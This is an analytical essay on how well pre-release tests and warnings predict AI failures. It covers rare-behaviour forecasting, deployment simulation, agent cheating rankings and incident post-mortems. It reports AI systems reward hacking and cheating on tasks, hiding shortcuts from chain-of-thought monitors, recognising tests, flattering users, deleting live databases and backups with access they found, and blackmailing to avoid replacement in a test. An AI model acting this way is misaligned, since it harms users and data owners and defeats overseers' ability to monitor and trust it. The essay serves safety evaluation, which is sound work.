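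*Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* (Jones, Tong and colleagues, 2025) describes a way to learn more from tests in which nothing goes wrong. A model can reply differently each time it receives the same query, so a query has some probability of producing a bad reply even if none appears in the test. Researchers can often measure this probability, even when it is tiny, by sending the query many times or by calculating directly how likely the model is to write a particular harmful sentence.

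The researchers then looked at how the risk from the worst queries grows as the number of queries increases. Let *Q*(*n*) be the probability of a bad reply that only 1 query in *n* reaches or exceeds. This is roughly the risk from the worst of *n* queries. The method converts each probability *p* into a score,

*s* = −ln(−ln *p*),

which rises as *p* rises. Among the riskiest queries, the theory of extreme values suggests that the scores should follow a straight line when plotted against the logarithm of *n*:

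ln(1/*n*) = *as* + *b*.

The researchers find *a* and *b* from the ten riskiest queries in the test. They then rearrange the equation to get the score for a much larger *n*, and convert it back into a probability:

*s*(*n*) = −(ln *n* + *b*)/*a*, and *Q*(*n*) = exp(−exp(−*s*(*n*))).

The logarithm of *Q*(*n*) therefore shrinks towards zero by the same factor each time *n* grows tenfold. Suppose a developer tests 1,000 queries. The worst has a 1 in 10,000 chance of producing a bad reply, and the tenth worst, which stands for the worst of 100, has a 1 in a million chance. In powers of ten these are −4 and −6, so the factor is 4/6, or two thirds. (The fitted values are *a* = −5.68 and *b* = −19.5.) The developer can forecast the risk at larger scales by multiplying −4 by two thirds for each further tenfold increase in queries.

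| Number of queries | Power of ten | Chance that the worst query gives a bad reply |
|---|---|---|
| 100 (measured) | −6 | 1 in 1,000,000 |
| 1,000 (measured) | −4 | 1 in 10,000 |
| 10,000 (forecast) | −2.67 | 1 in 460 |
| 100,000 (forecast) | −1.78 | 1 in 60 |
| 1,000,000 (forecast) | −1.19 | 1 in 15 |

The formula's probabilities can never exceed 1, which prevents an error that simple extrapolation could produce. The risk grew a hundredfold between 100 and 1,000 queries, and someone who expected that growth to continue would predict certain failure at 100,000.

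The total risk is larger than the risk from the worst query, because many others are almost as bad. If all the queries in this example follow the same curve, the chance of at least one bad reply is about 1 in 6,000 when the model answers the 1,000 test queries once each, and about 10% when it answers 100,000 queries. A developer who only read the 1,000 test replies would almost certainly see nothing wrong.

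Jones and colleagues tested their forecasts on requests for help with dangerous chemical and biological substances. When they used 900 queries to forecast the worst of 90,000, 86% of their forecasts were within a factor of ten of the true risk. Over a wider range of test sizes, the average error was 1.7 powers of ten, or about fiftyfold. Underestimates are the worse kind of error because they make a model look safer than it is, and they made up 34% of the forecasts, compared with 72% for a simpler statistical method.

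Most of these tests concerned the probability of one particular harmful sentence, which is easy to calculate but is only one of many possible harmful answers. In a smaller test with full replies, Jones and colleagues correctly predicted in 75% of cases whether the worst query would produce a bad reply more than half the time. They also had some success with multiple-choice questions about whether a model would seek power or resist shutdown, but a model might act differently when doing real work.

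Woods and Cook found that people predict the kind of human error better than the number of errors. This method forecasts the number of failures, but someone has to name the kind first. The method also assumes that queries after release will be like those in the test. Jones and colleagues did not study what happens when users change what they ask, and their largest forecasts covered only about a thousand times as many queries as the test.

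### Replaying real conversations

Developers can make a test resemble real use by building it from real conversations. In *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, Williams, Sheahan and colleagues at OpenAI started with ChatGPT conversations that people had had with an earlier model. They removed identifying details, cut each conversation off after one of the user's messages and had the unreleased model write the next reply. Another model then checked the replies for 20 kinds of misbehaviour, such as sexual content or deceiving the user about using a tool.

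The researchers used the share of bad replies as a forecast. After the release, they used the same checks to measure how often the new model misbehaved with real users. They analysed about 1.3 million conversations in all, from August 2025 to March 2026. For one model, GPT-5.4, they fixed their forecasts before looking at the real rates. By then, however, the model was already in use, and they had updated their method since its release. This is close to the prospective study needed to test Reason's theory, and it took months instead of decades to produce results.

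The forecasts were good at predicting whether a problem would become more or less common, and better than OpenAI's usual tests, which use difficult prompts that have caused trouble before. In the 13 cases where both methods covered a problem and its rate changed at least 1.5-fold, the replayed conversations gave the right direction 12 times and the usual tests 7 times. Across three releases, the forecast and actual rates had a correlation of 0.91 on a logarithmic scale.

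That correlation is less impressive than it looks, because some kinds of misbehaviour are around a hundred times as common as others, and a forecaster who assumed that nothing would change might also get a high correlation. The same doubt arose about safety climate surveys, but Williams and colleagues compared their forecasts with ones that assumed no change. The table shows how many kinds of misbehaviour the GPT-5.4 forecast predicted more accurately than each alternative did.

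| Change in the real rate | Closer than assuming no change | Closer than an estimate from difficult prompts |
|---|---|---|
| At least 1.5-fold | 8 of 11 | 4 of 4 |
| Less than 1.5-fold | 3 of 9 | 2 of 5 |
| All | 11 of 20 | 6 of 9 |

Overall, the forecasts were not significantly better than assuming that GPT-5.4 would behave like the model before it. They did better on problems whose rate changed a lot, which are the ones a developer most needs to know about. But a developer could only have identified those problems after the release, and would have had to decide before it whether a forecast change was real.

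The largest error concerned "calculator hacking", in which a model uses a web browser as a calculator but behaves as if it had searched for information. Williams and colleagues forecast 1.7 cases per 100,000 replies, but the real rate was 35.2, about 21 times as high. They traced most of the error to differences between their test setup and the real ChatGPT, and calculated that without those differences their largest error for any problem would have been about 2.5-fold. They have since corrected what they think was the main fault. Because they made this diagnosis after seeing the real rate, forecasts for later models will be a fairer test of it.

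Replaying conversations also makes the model less likely to recognise the test. When shown records of its own work, GPT-5.2 classified at least 98.9% of those from each set of ordinary tests as tests, but only 5.1% of replayed conversations and 5.4% of real ones. If a model behaves differently when it recognises a test, ordinary tests may poorly predict its behaviour with users.

OpenAI acknowledges that outside evaluators generally can't get this kind of evidence, because users' conversations are private. Williams and colleagues therefore repeated the forecasts with WildChat, a public collection of conversations from 2023 and 2024. The average error rose from 1.75-fold to 2.44-fold. The forecasts from public conversations were right about which of two models would misbehave more in 64% of comparisons, when guessing would give 50%. Such forecasts are useful to a regulator who has nothing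 better, but the developer still has the best evidence about its own product.

### Comparing models by how often they cheat

A buyer choosing between models may need only a general prediction of which will fail more often, not an exact rate. In December 2026, the security company Gray Swan launched the *Frontier Hazard Tracker*, which offers such a prediction for cheating by AI agents. An agent cheats if it takes a shortcut that appears to complete a task but defeats the task's purpose or breaks its limits. In one example from *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals* (Faisal, 2026), an agent that had to free storage space deleted a file that another team was still using.

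Gray Swan tested 20 models in 25 scenarios and averaged the share of runs in which each model cheated. The table shows nine of the results.

| Model | Developer | Runs with cheating |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | OpenAI | 0.8% |
| GPT-6.2 Sol | OpenAI | 1.1% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | Anthropic | 4.1% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | Anthropic | 4.1% |
| Gemini 4 Neon | Google | 8.0% |
| Claude Opus 5 | Anthropic | 14.1% |
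| Gemini 4 Hydrogen | Google | 18.6% |
| Grok 4.7 | SpaceXAI | 50.9% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | Google | 62.8% |

These differences are far larger than any that researchers have found between workplaces with good and bad safety climates. A company that gave each model 1,000 tasks like Gray Swan's could expect about 8 cases of cheating from GPT-6.2 Astra and 628 from Gemini 3.8 Flash, though it couldn't predict which tasks would be affected. The developer is a poor predictor of how often a model cheats, since the rates for Google's models range from 8.0% to 62.8%.

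Small differences mean much less. According to Faisal, the margin of error for Claude Opus 5.5 runs from 1.2% to 7.8%, so its true rate could be close to that of GPT-6.2 Sol or of Gemini 4 Neon. An average can also hide differences between scenarios. A model would score 4% whether it cheated in 4% of the runs in every scenario or in every run of one scenario and never in the other 24. In the second case, a company whose work resembled that one scenario would see a cheating rate far above 4%.

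The measured rate of cheating also depends on how closely auditors look, as it does in accident investigations. *Every Model Cheats* (Kouremetis, 2026) compares audits of Cybench, a set of cybersecurity tasks. The American standards agency NIST had found cheating in 0.3% of its records, and another audit had found it in 3.4% of successful runs. Kouremetis examined 1,518 runs by 22 models and found cheating in 37.1% of successful runs when models had no instruction against it. The audits covered different models and counted in different ways, so closer scrutiny may explain only part of the gap. But NIST itself warned that its method could have missed cases.

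When Kouremetis gave the models strict orders not to cheat, their overall cheating rate fell from 33.0% to 8.5%, but four models cheated more often. A buyer whose instructions differ from the tester's may therefore get a different rate, and perhaps a different ranking of the models.

Gray Swan pays for its public tests itself, though it also sells private ones to AI developers. Its ranking is good evidence of how these models behave in its scenarios. To find out how well the ranking predicts their behaviour at work, someone would have to measure how often the models cheat when real customers use them and compare the results with the ranking, as Williams and colleagues did for ChatGPT.

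### Failures that tests leave out

Tests are weakest for failures that are very rare or that nobody has seen before. If a catastrophic failure happens once in 10 million conversations, a developer who replays 1 million has about a 10% chance of including even one case. For a 95% chance, the developer would need to replay about 30 million. Williams and colleagues suggest replaying more of the conversations that are likely to cause trouble and then correcting for the imbalance, but the developer needs some idea of which conversations those are.

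Old conversations can't reveal much about failures that depend on new abilities, because nobody was using those abilities at the time. Williams and colleagues searched their replayed conversations for unfamiliar problems as well as known ones, and report that this search would have found calculator hacking before GPT-5.1 came out. They call this limited evidence because it involves one fairly common problem and they reached the result after the fact.

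Agents are harder to test than chatbots because they change files, send messages and use other programs. Developers can't safely test an unreleased model's actions on live systems. Williams and colleagues had another model imitate the responses of these systems, using copies of the original files and records of earlier work. At first, a model comparing real and imitated sessions mistook the imitation for the real one only 11.6% of the time. With all the extra material, this rose to 49.5%, about what guessing would produce. A small difference that the comparing model overlooked could still affect how an agent behaves.

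Agents may also behave differently in groups. Vaid (2026), in *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking*, ran 17 experiments with 20,111 agents based on six leading models. Agents that rarely cheated alone usually did so after seeing a teammate cheat. When agents saw that a teammate's cheating had been accepted, 94% cheated. In networks of 256 agents, 44% of those with a cheating neighbour cheated, compared with 2% of the others.

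A developer who tested such agents one at a time could correctly measure a low rate of cheating and still badly underestimate how often they would cheat in a team. The danger depends on a combination, as it did at Zurich. But Vaid put thousands of agents in groups and varied what they saw, and so could measure this combination before anyone was harmed. People testing AI can do this for any combination they think of, but there are far too many to test them all.

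### Gradual scores and sudden changes

Developers also test for abilities that would make a model dangerous if misused. Anthropic uses two thresholds for chemical and biological weapons. According to Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Mythos 5.1, a model reaches the lower threshold if it could meaningfully help someone with basic technical training make a known weapon. It reaches the higher threshold if it could replace the rare experts needed to develop a new weapon. Anthropic judged, "with some uncertainty", that Mythos 5.1 had passed the lower threshold but not the higher.

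Its successor, Mythos 5.2, came out in November 2026. The commentator Zvi Mowshowitz reviewed the test results and agreed that it had not reached the higher threshold either. In one exercise, graders estimated that people would have needed 15 working days to reproduce the teams' work without the model, up from 8.4 for an earlier model, Claude Opus 5.5. But no team's report scored above 3 out of 10 for feasibility, and the model still misjudged which ideas were new and which details mattered.

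Mowshowitz (2026), in *Fable and Mythos 5.2*, sees this as one more in a series of modest improvements. He expects someone will eventually find a way to overcome the models' remaining weaknesses, causing a sudden change, and is "not convinced that this methodology will catch that day in advance".

Steady progress could produce such a change. Suppose a project has ten steps and fails if any one goes wrong. A model that gets each step right 80% of the time completes the project 11% of the time. At 90% it succeeds 35% of the time, and at 99% it succeeds 90% of the time. A tester who tracked only whether projects were completed would see few successes for years and then a rapid rise. Measuring each step could reveal the rise in advance, but only if the tester knew what all the steps were and whether people could help the model with the hardest ones.

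This is a reason to doubt that tests will give much warning, but not evidence that they have already failed. Mowshowitz thought it unlikely that the improvement in Mythos 5.2 had made it dangerous enough to cross the threshold, and he asked Anthropic to say what higher score would have. If a developer publishes that score before testing a model, other people can check whether the model reached it. They can't tell whether any score would have crossed the threshold if the developer decides only after seeing the results.

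## What was known beforehand about AI failures that reached users

AI developers have published accounts of some of their failures within days or weeks, often describing the checks they had made beforehand. Readers can ask the same questions about these failures that investigators asked about the shuttle's foam and Eastern's missing seals: who had noticed the problem, how precisely they described it, and what else was competing for attention. Developers mostly wrote these accounts after learning what had gone wrong, so the accounts need to be read as cautiously as any accident report.

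### The flattering version of ChatGPT

On 24 and 25 April 2025 OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, a model used in ChatGPT. The update made the model noticeably more sycophantic, meaning that its answers were aimed too much at pleasing users. It flattered them and encouraged their anger, doubts and impulsive plans. OpenAI changed the model's standing instructions on the night of Sunday 27 April and began restoring the previous version the next day.

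OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) explains in unusual detail how the April update made the model more sycophantic. In reinforcement learning, the model writes replies, the developer scores them with several "reward signals", and the model is adjusted to make high-scoring replies more likely. The April update added a signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, along with changes involving memory and fresher data. Each change had looked beneficial by itself. OpenAI's early assessment was that together they had weakened the main reward signal, which had been holding sycophancy in check.

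Before the release, staff tested the model on sets of questions, including some about its behaviour, and the results generally looked good. They also ran an A/B test, giving the new version to a small number of users and comparing their reactions with those of users who had the old one. The users with the new version seemed to like it. Experienced staff then spent time talking to the model, and some reported that its behaviour "felt" slightly off.

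OpenAI's staff had discussed the risk of sycophancy for some time, and the company's published rules for its models discouraged it. But no pre-release test measured it, and nobody had specifically asked the expert testers to look for it. OpenAI's researchers were studying related problems, such as users' emotional reliance on the model, but that work was not yet part of the release process.

People at OpenAI knew about the general danger, but the warning about this particular update was vague. The Babcock & Wilcox engineer who wrote about Davis-Besse had described a mechanism and its likely result, whereas the testers' impression that the model was "slightly off" described neither. Some of the testers were more concerned about the model's tone and style. OpenAI chose to rely on favourable figures over the testers' impression, and a week later called that "the wrong call".

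A hypothetical example shows how A/B test results could mislead. Suppose that 1 update in 20 has a serious behavioural flaw, and that testers have doubts about 80% of the flawed updates and 30% of the sound ones. When testers have doubts, the chance of a flaw rises from 5% to about 12%. If a good A/B result is three times as likely for a sound update as for a flawed one, it lowers the chance to about 4.5%, and releasing the update looks reasonable. But if users like flattery, a sycophantic model will do about as well in the A/B test as a sound one, so a good result is not evidence that the update is sound, and the chance of a flaw stays at about 12%.

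OpenAI had reason to suspect this, because A/B tests partly measure thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, and the update had trained the model on the same kind of rating. If users reward agreeable replies, training on their ratings makes the model too agreeable, and the same preference keeps the test from detecting the flaw. That preference could have undermined both training and testing, much as a single maintenance job at Überlingen disabled two defences at once.

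OpenAI has since promised to block releases because of qualitative doubts, even when the measurements look good. How many sound updates this will block depends on how often testers have doubts about them. OpenAI had made five major updates to GPT-4o in the year before its account, but it did not report whether testers had felt uneasy about any that caused no trouble. Outsiders therefore can't tell whether testers often described updates as "slightly off" or rarely did.

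### Three faults in Anthropic's servers

In August and early September 2025, users of Anthropic's Claude models complained that the answers were getting worse. According to InfoQ's *Anthropic Reveals Three Infrastructure Bugs behind Claude Performance Issues* (2025), the problem looked at first like normal variation in performance. The cause turned out to be three separate faults in the infrastructure that runs the models.

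The Decoder's *Anthropic explains recent Claude quality drop* reports that some requests went to the wrong servers, some replies contained odd characters or broken code, and the system chose lower-quality responses more often than it should have. Anthropic admitted that the problems had gone unnoticed internally for too long.

The warnings in this case were users' complaints, which were early but unspecific. Three overlapping faults probably made them harder to interpret, because the symptoms didn't fit a single cause. Popular products also attract complaints when nothing is wrong, so Anthropic would have needed to know how many to expect in an ordinary month.

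Even a sound routine test can easily miss a fault that affects only some requests. In an invented example, a model normally answers 80% of 1,000 test questions correctly, and a fault halves its accuracy on 2% of requests. The expected score falls from 80% to 79.2%, but scores on a test of that size typically vary by about 1.3 points by chance. A tester would need about 20,000 questions to detect the drop reliably. A service that handles a million requests a day would give degraded answers to 20,000 of them, so users would probably notice the fault first.

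Anthropic also posted dated notices while the incident was open. Its *Model output quality* (2025) shows that at 18:30 UTC on 12 September the company added an older model, Opus 3, to those affected by the second fault. Ten minutes later it announced that it had found the root causes and taken steps against each. It published its full explanation on 17 September. Notices posted during an incident contain much less detail than a finished report, but they could not be shaped by knowledge of how the incident ended.

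The faults also show that testing a model before release, however thorough, cannot find a weakness that enters the servers months later.

### A penalty on written reasoning

Many models write out their reasoning, known as a chain of thought, before they answer. Developers read it for signs of misbehaviour, such as a plan to take a shortcut that earns a good score without doing the task. This works only if the model keeps writing such plans down. Penalising a model for what it writes in its reasoning may teach it to stop mentioning shortcuts while still taking them.

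Google found evidence of this in a small, non-product training run where a penalty for shortcuts had accidentally applied to the model's reasoning. Cheng (2026), in *Vincent Cheng's Shortform*, quotes the results from Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026). During training, words associated with shortcuts became 61% less frequent in the reasoning, while features of the model's solutions that suggest shortcuts became 26% more common. The share of shortcuts that the model took without mentioning them rose from 11.2% to 36.4%.

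If shortcuts also rose by 26%, then for every 100 at the start there were 126 at the end, and the silent ones increased from about 11 to 46. Someone who monitored only the reasoning would have seen a large improvement while the behaviour got worse. Under-reporting of workplace injuries can mislead managers in the same way.

Google also examined a comparable run in which the grader could not see the reasoning. The model mentioned shortcuts about as often at the end of that run as at the beginning, which is good evidence that the penalty caused the change. *Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely* (Dragan and Popa, 2026) uses the accident as an example of why Google does not penalise what its models write in their reasoning.

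Other developers made similar mistakes with models that they did release. Redwood Research's *Anthropic repeatedly accidentally trained against the CoT, demonstrating inadequate processes* describes an error that exposed the model's reasoning to the scoring system in about 8% of training episodes for Claude Mythos Preview. The same error affected Opus 4.6 and Sonnet 4.6. Anthropic had already found a smaller error of this kind in Opus 4.6 and disclosed it in that model's system card, a developer's published report on a model's tests and risks. Like Eastern, Anthropic knew about one instance but did not realise how widespread this type of fault was.

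Redwood Research estimated, in what it called wild speculation, that someone could have noticed the larger error in a few hours by inspecting 100 random samples of what the scoring system received. If 8% of samples are faulty, an inspector who recognises the fault when it appears has about a 1 in 4,000 chance (0.92^100) of missing it in 100 samples. The smaller error affected fewer than 1 sample in 10,000, so the same inspection would have had at most a 1% chance of finding it. For a 95% chance, the inspector would have needed to read at least 30,000 samples.

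A developer can use a computer to test whether an automated grader's score depends on a model's reasoning, by altering the reasoning in a sample, leaving everything else unchanged, and checking whether the score changes. OpenAI had let automated graders see the reasoning in some of its training. According to Redwood Research's *A review of “Investigating the consequences of accidentally grading CoT during RL”*, the company discovered this by building an automatic detector and running it on past training runs. OpenAI found no clear sign that the affected models' reasoning had become less informative, though it could not rule out effects that are harder to measure.

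People can find this latent condition before it causes harm because they can state exactly what the fault is. Sycophancy is harder to find in advance because someone first has to decide how much agreement is too much. Finding that reasoning was exposed also does not show how dangerous the exposure was. Redwood Research noted that Anthropic's case for the models' safety did not rely much on reading the reasoning, and Redwood did not regard these errors as typical of the company's safety work.

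### Agents with access to live data

In July 2026 an AI agent running on Claude Opus 5 mistook a live database for a test copy and destroyed it. *«База данных уничтожена. Виноват я»* ("The database is destroyed. I am to blame") (Antipov, 2026) reports that backups saved only part of the data and draws a lesson about the consequences of unrestricted permissions.

A very similar incident had been in the news three months earlier. Mallett (2026), in *An AI Agent Wiped a Company Database*, reported that an agent in the coding tool Cursor had erased a company's database in nine seconds. Smith (2026), in *The Cursor Agent That Deleted a Startup's Database in 9 Seconds*, identified the company as PocketOS. According to Smith, the agent was doing a routine task when it found a key to the company's cloud account in the code. It used the key to delete the live database and the backups.

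A reader of the April story could have predicted that more agents with access to live data would delete some of it. They could have named the weakness, the likely damage and the remedy, but not the company or the date. The prediction would have come true in July, and probably again by October, when Tom's Hardware's *Unsupervised AI agent reportedly deletes TV show’s entire edit weeks before release* described an agent with access to a production server.

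Many developers had presumably given agents the same access and lost nothing, which may be why the risk seemed acceptable. But a company doesn't need a good estimate of the risk to act. Suppose the yearly chance of losing the database is 1 in 1,000 and the loss would cost $1 million. The expected loss is $1,000 a year, which would pay for many hours of restricting the agent's permissions and storing a backup where the agent can't reach it. If the true chance is five times lower, the work is still worthwhile as long as it costs less than $200 a year.

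### From a system card to later failures

All these cases start from a failure and look back for warnings. Testing how well warnings predict failures requires starting from the warnings and counting how many came true. System cards are useful for this because developers usually publish them when they release a model, before they know how it will behave in public use.

Anthropic's May 2025 system card for Claude Opus 4 described several flaws. In one test set at a fictional company, the model read emails showing that it would soon be replaced and that the engineer responsible was having an affair, and it often threatened to reveal the affair. In other tests, it took drastic steps against users who seemed to be doing something seriously wrong, such as locking them out of a computer system. It also sometimes wrote code that passed a test without solving the problem. The table compares these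 three flaws with later events.

| Flaw named in May 2025 | What happened later |
|---|---|
| Blackmail to avoid replacement | No well-documented case in ordinary use seems to have followed |
| Drastic steps without permission | Claude models destroyed live data in 2026, but apparently by mistake |
| Passing tests without solving the problem | Later Claude models still cheated in Gray Swan's tests, which are not ordinary use |

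Even the warnings on this short list are hard to score as right or wrong. The lack of known blackmail cases doesn't make the first one a false alarm. Anthropic had found the behaviour rare and difficult to provoke, and did not think it reflected how the model acted in ordinary situations, so the lack of cases is consistent with the card. A blackmailed person might also have kept quiet.

The deleted databases are examples of the second flaw if it means doing something drastic that nobody asked for, but not if it means acting against a suspected wrongdoer. Someone who chooses the definition after reading about the databases can make it seem that the deletions were foreseeable from the card or that they weren't. The later failures also involved different models, so at best they show that a type of flaw persisted across a developer's products.

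The card omitted some problems for good reason. It described a model, so it could not have covered faults that entered Anthropic's servers in August. Citing a separate risk report, Redwood Research lists Opus 4 among the models whose reasoning had been exposed to scoring, apparently because Anthropic had not made its priorities clear.

One card with three flaws can't establish a success rate. A better study would use the cards for many models and set the rules for matching flaws to later events before anyone looked at those events. It would also need a comparison list of plausible flaws that the cards did not mention. If 20 of 100 named flaws later caused trouble, compared with only 2 of 100 unnamed ones, the cards would be informative. They would not be if 20 of the unnamed flaws also caused trouble. The researchers would also have to record which flaws were repaired, as they would when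 testing a safety survey.

### What incident databases leave out

Researchers who study AI failures in bulk usually turn to collections of incidents. The AI Incident Database, a public collection built largely from news reports, had entries numbered up to at least 1697 by late 2026. Entry 1697 concerns a former police officer in California who reportedly used a licence-plate reading system to track a woman and her romantic partners. This is a serious abuse, but the system may have worked as intended, so researchers can't treat the number of entries as a count of technical flaws.

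*Agent-Inflicted Damage*, from Cyera, which sells data security products, is narrower. It collects 188 cases in which AI agents caused damage without an attacker. These are enough to show that the problem is real and to sort it into types, but not to establish how common it is. If the cases came from 100,000 agents in use, about 1 agent in 530 caused recorded damage. If they came from 100 million, about 1 in 530,000 did.

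Comparisons between products have the same problem. Suppose one model appears in 30 incidents and another in 10. If people use the first model ten times as much, its incident rate per use is less than a third of the second's. Likewise, the number of incidents could rise from one year to the next because models got worse, because the same models had more users, or because more journalists were interested in the subject.

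Databases also miss flaws that sufferers don't recognise. A user may be delighted when a chatbot agrees with a bad plan, whereas a company that loses its data knows something went wrong. *Rolling Stone* described people whose delusions ChatGPT had reinforced, and *GPT 4o Sycophancy Post Mortem*, a critique of OpenAI's explanation, points out that this was happening before the April update made it worse. The critique adds, "I would love to know how often this actually happens." The frequency can't be worked out from news stories, because journalists have little reason to interview people whose chatbots gave them sensible advice.

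Outsiders depend on developers for much of the rest. OpenAI's first explanation of the April update, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, presented the behaviour as a side effect of trying to make the model useful and supportive. The critique called that explanation "paper thin". OpenAI published the fuller account, which described the testers' doubts, only later in the week. By then its staff knew which of the testers' remarks had mattered, so hindsight bias may have affected their judgement that, "looking back", these remarks had hinted at something important.

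Blind review would work for testers' doubts as well as for Zurich's rosters if developers kept dated notes from every release, including those that went well. If 5% of updates go badly wrong, a company that makes 20 updates a year would have about five bad ones after five years, too few for a precise answer. Ten such companies pooling their records over the same period would have about 50 bad updates and 950 uneventful ones for comparison.
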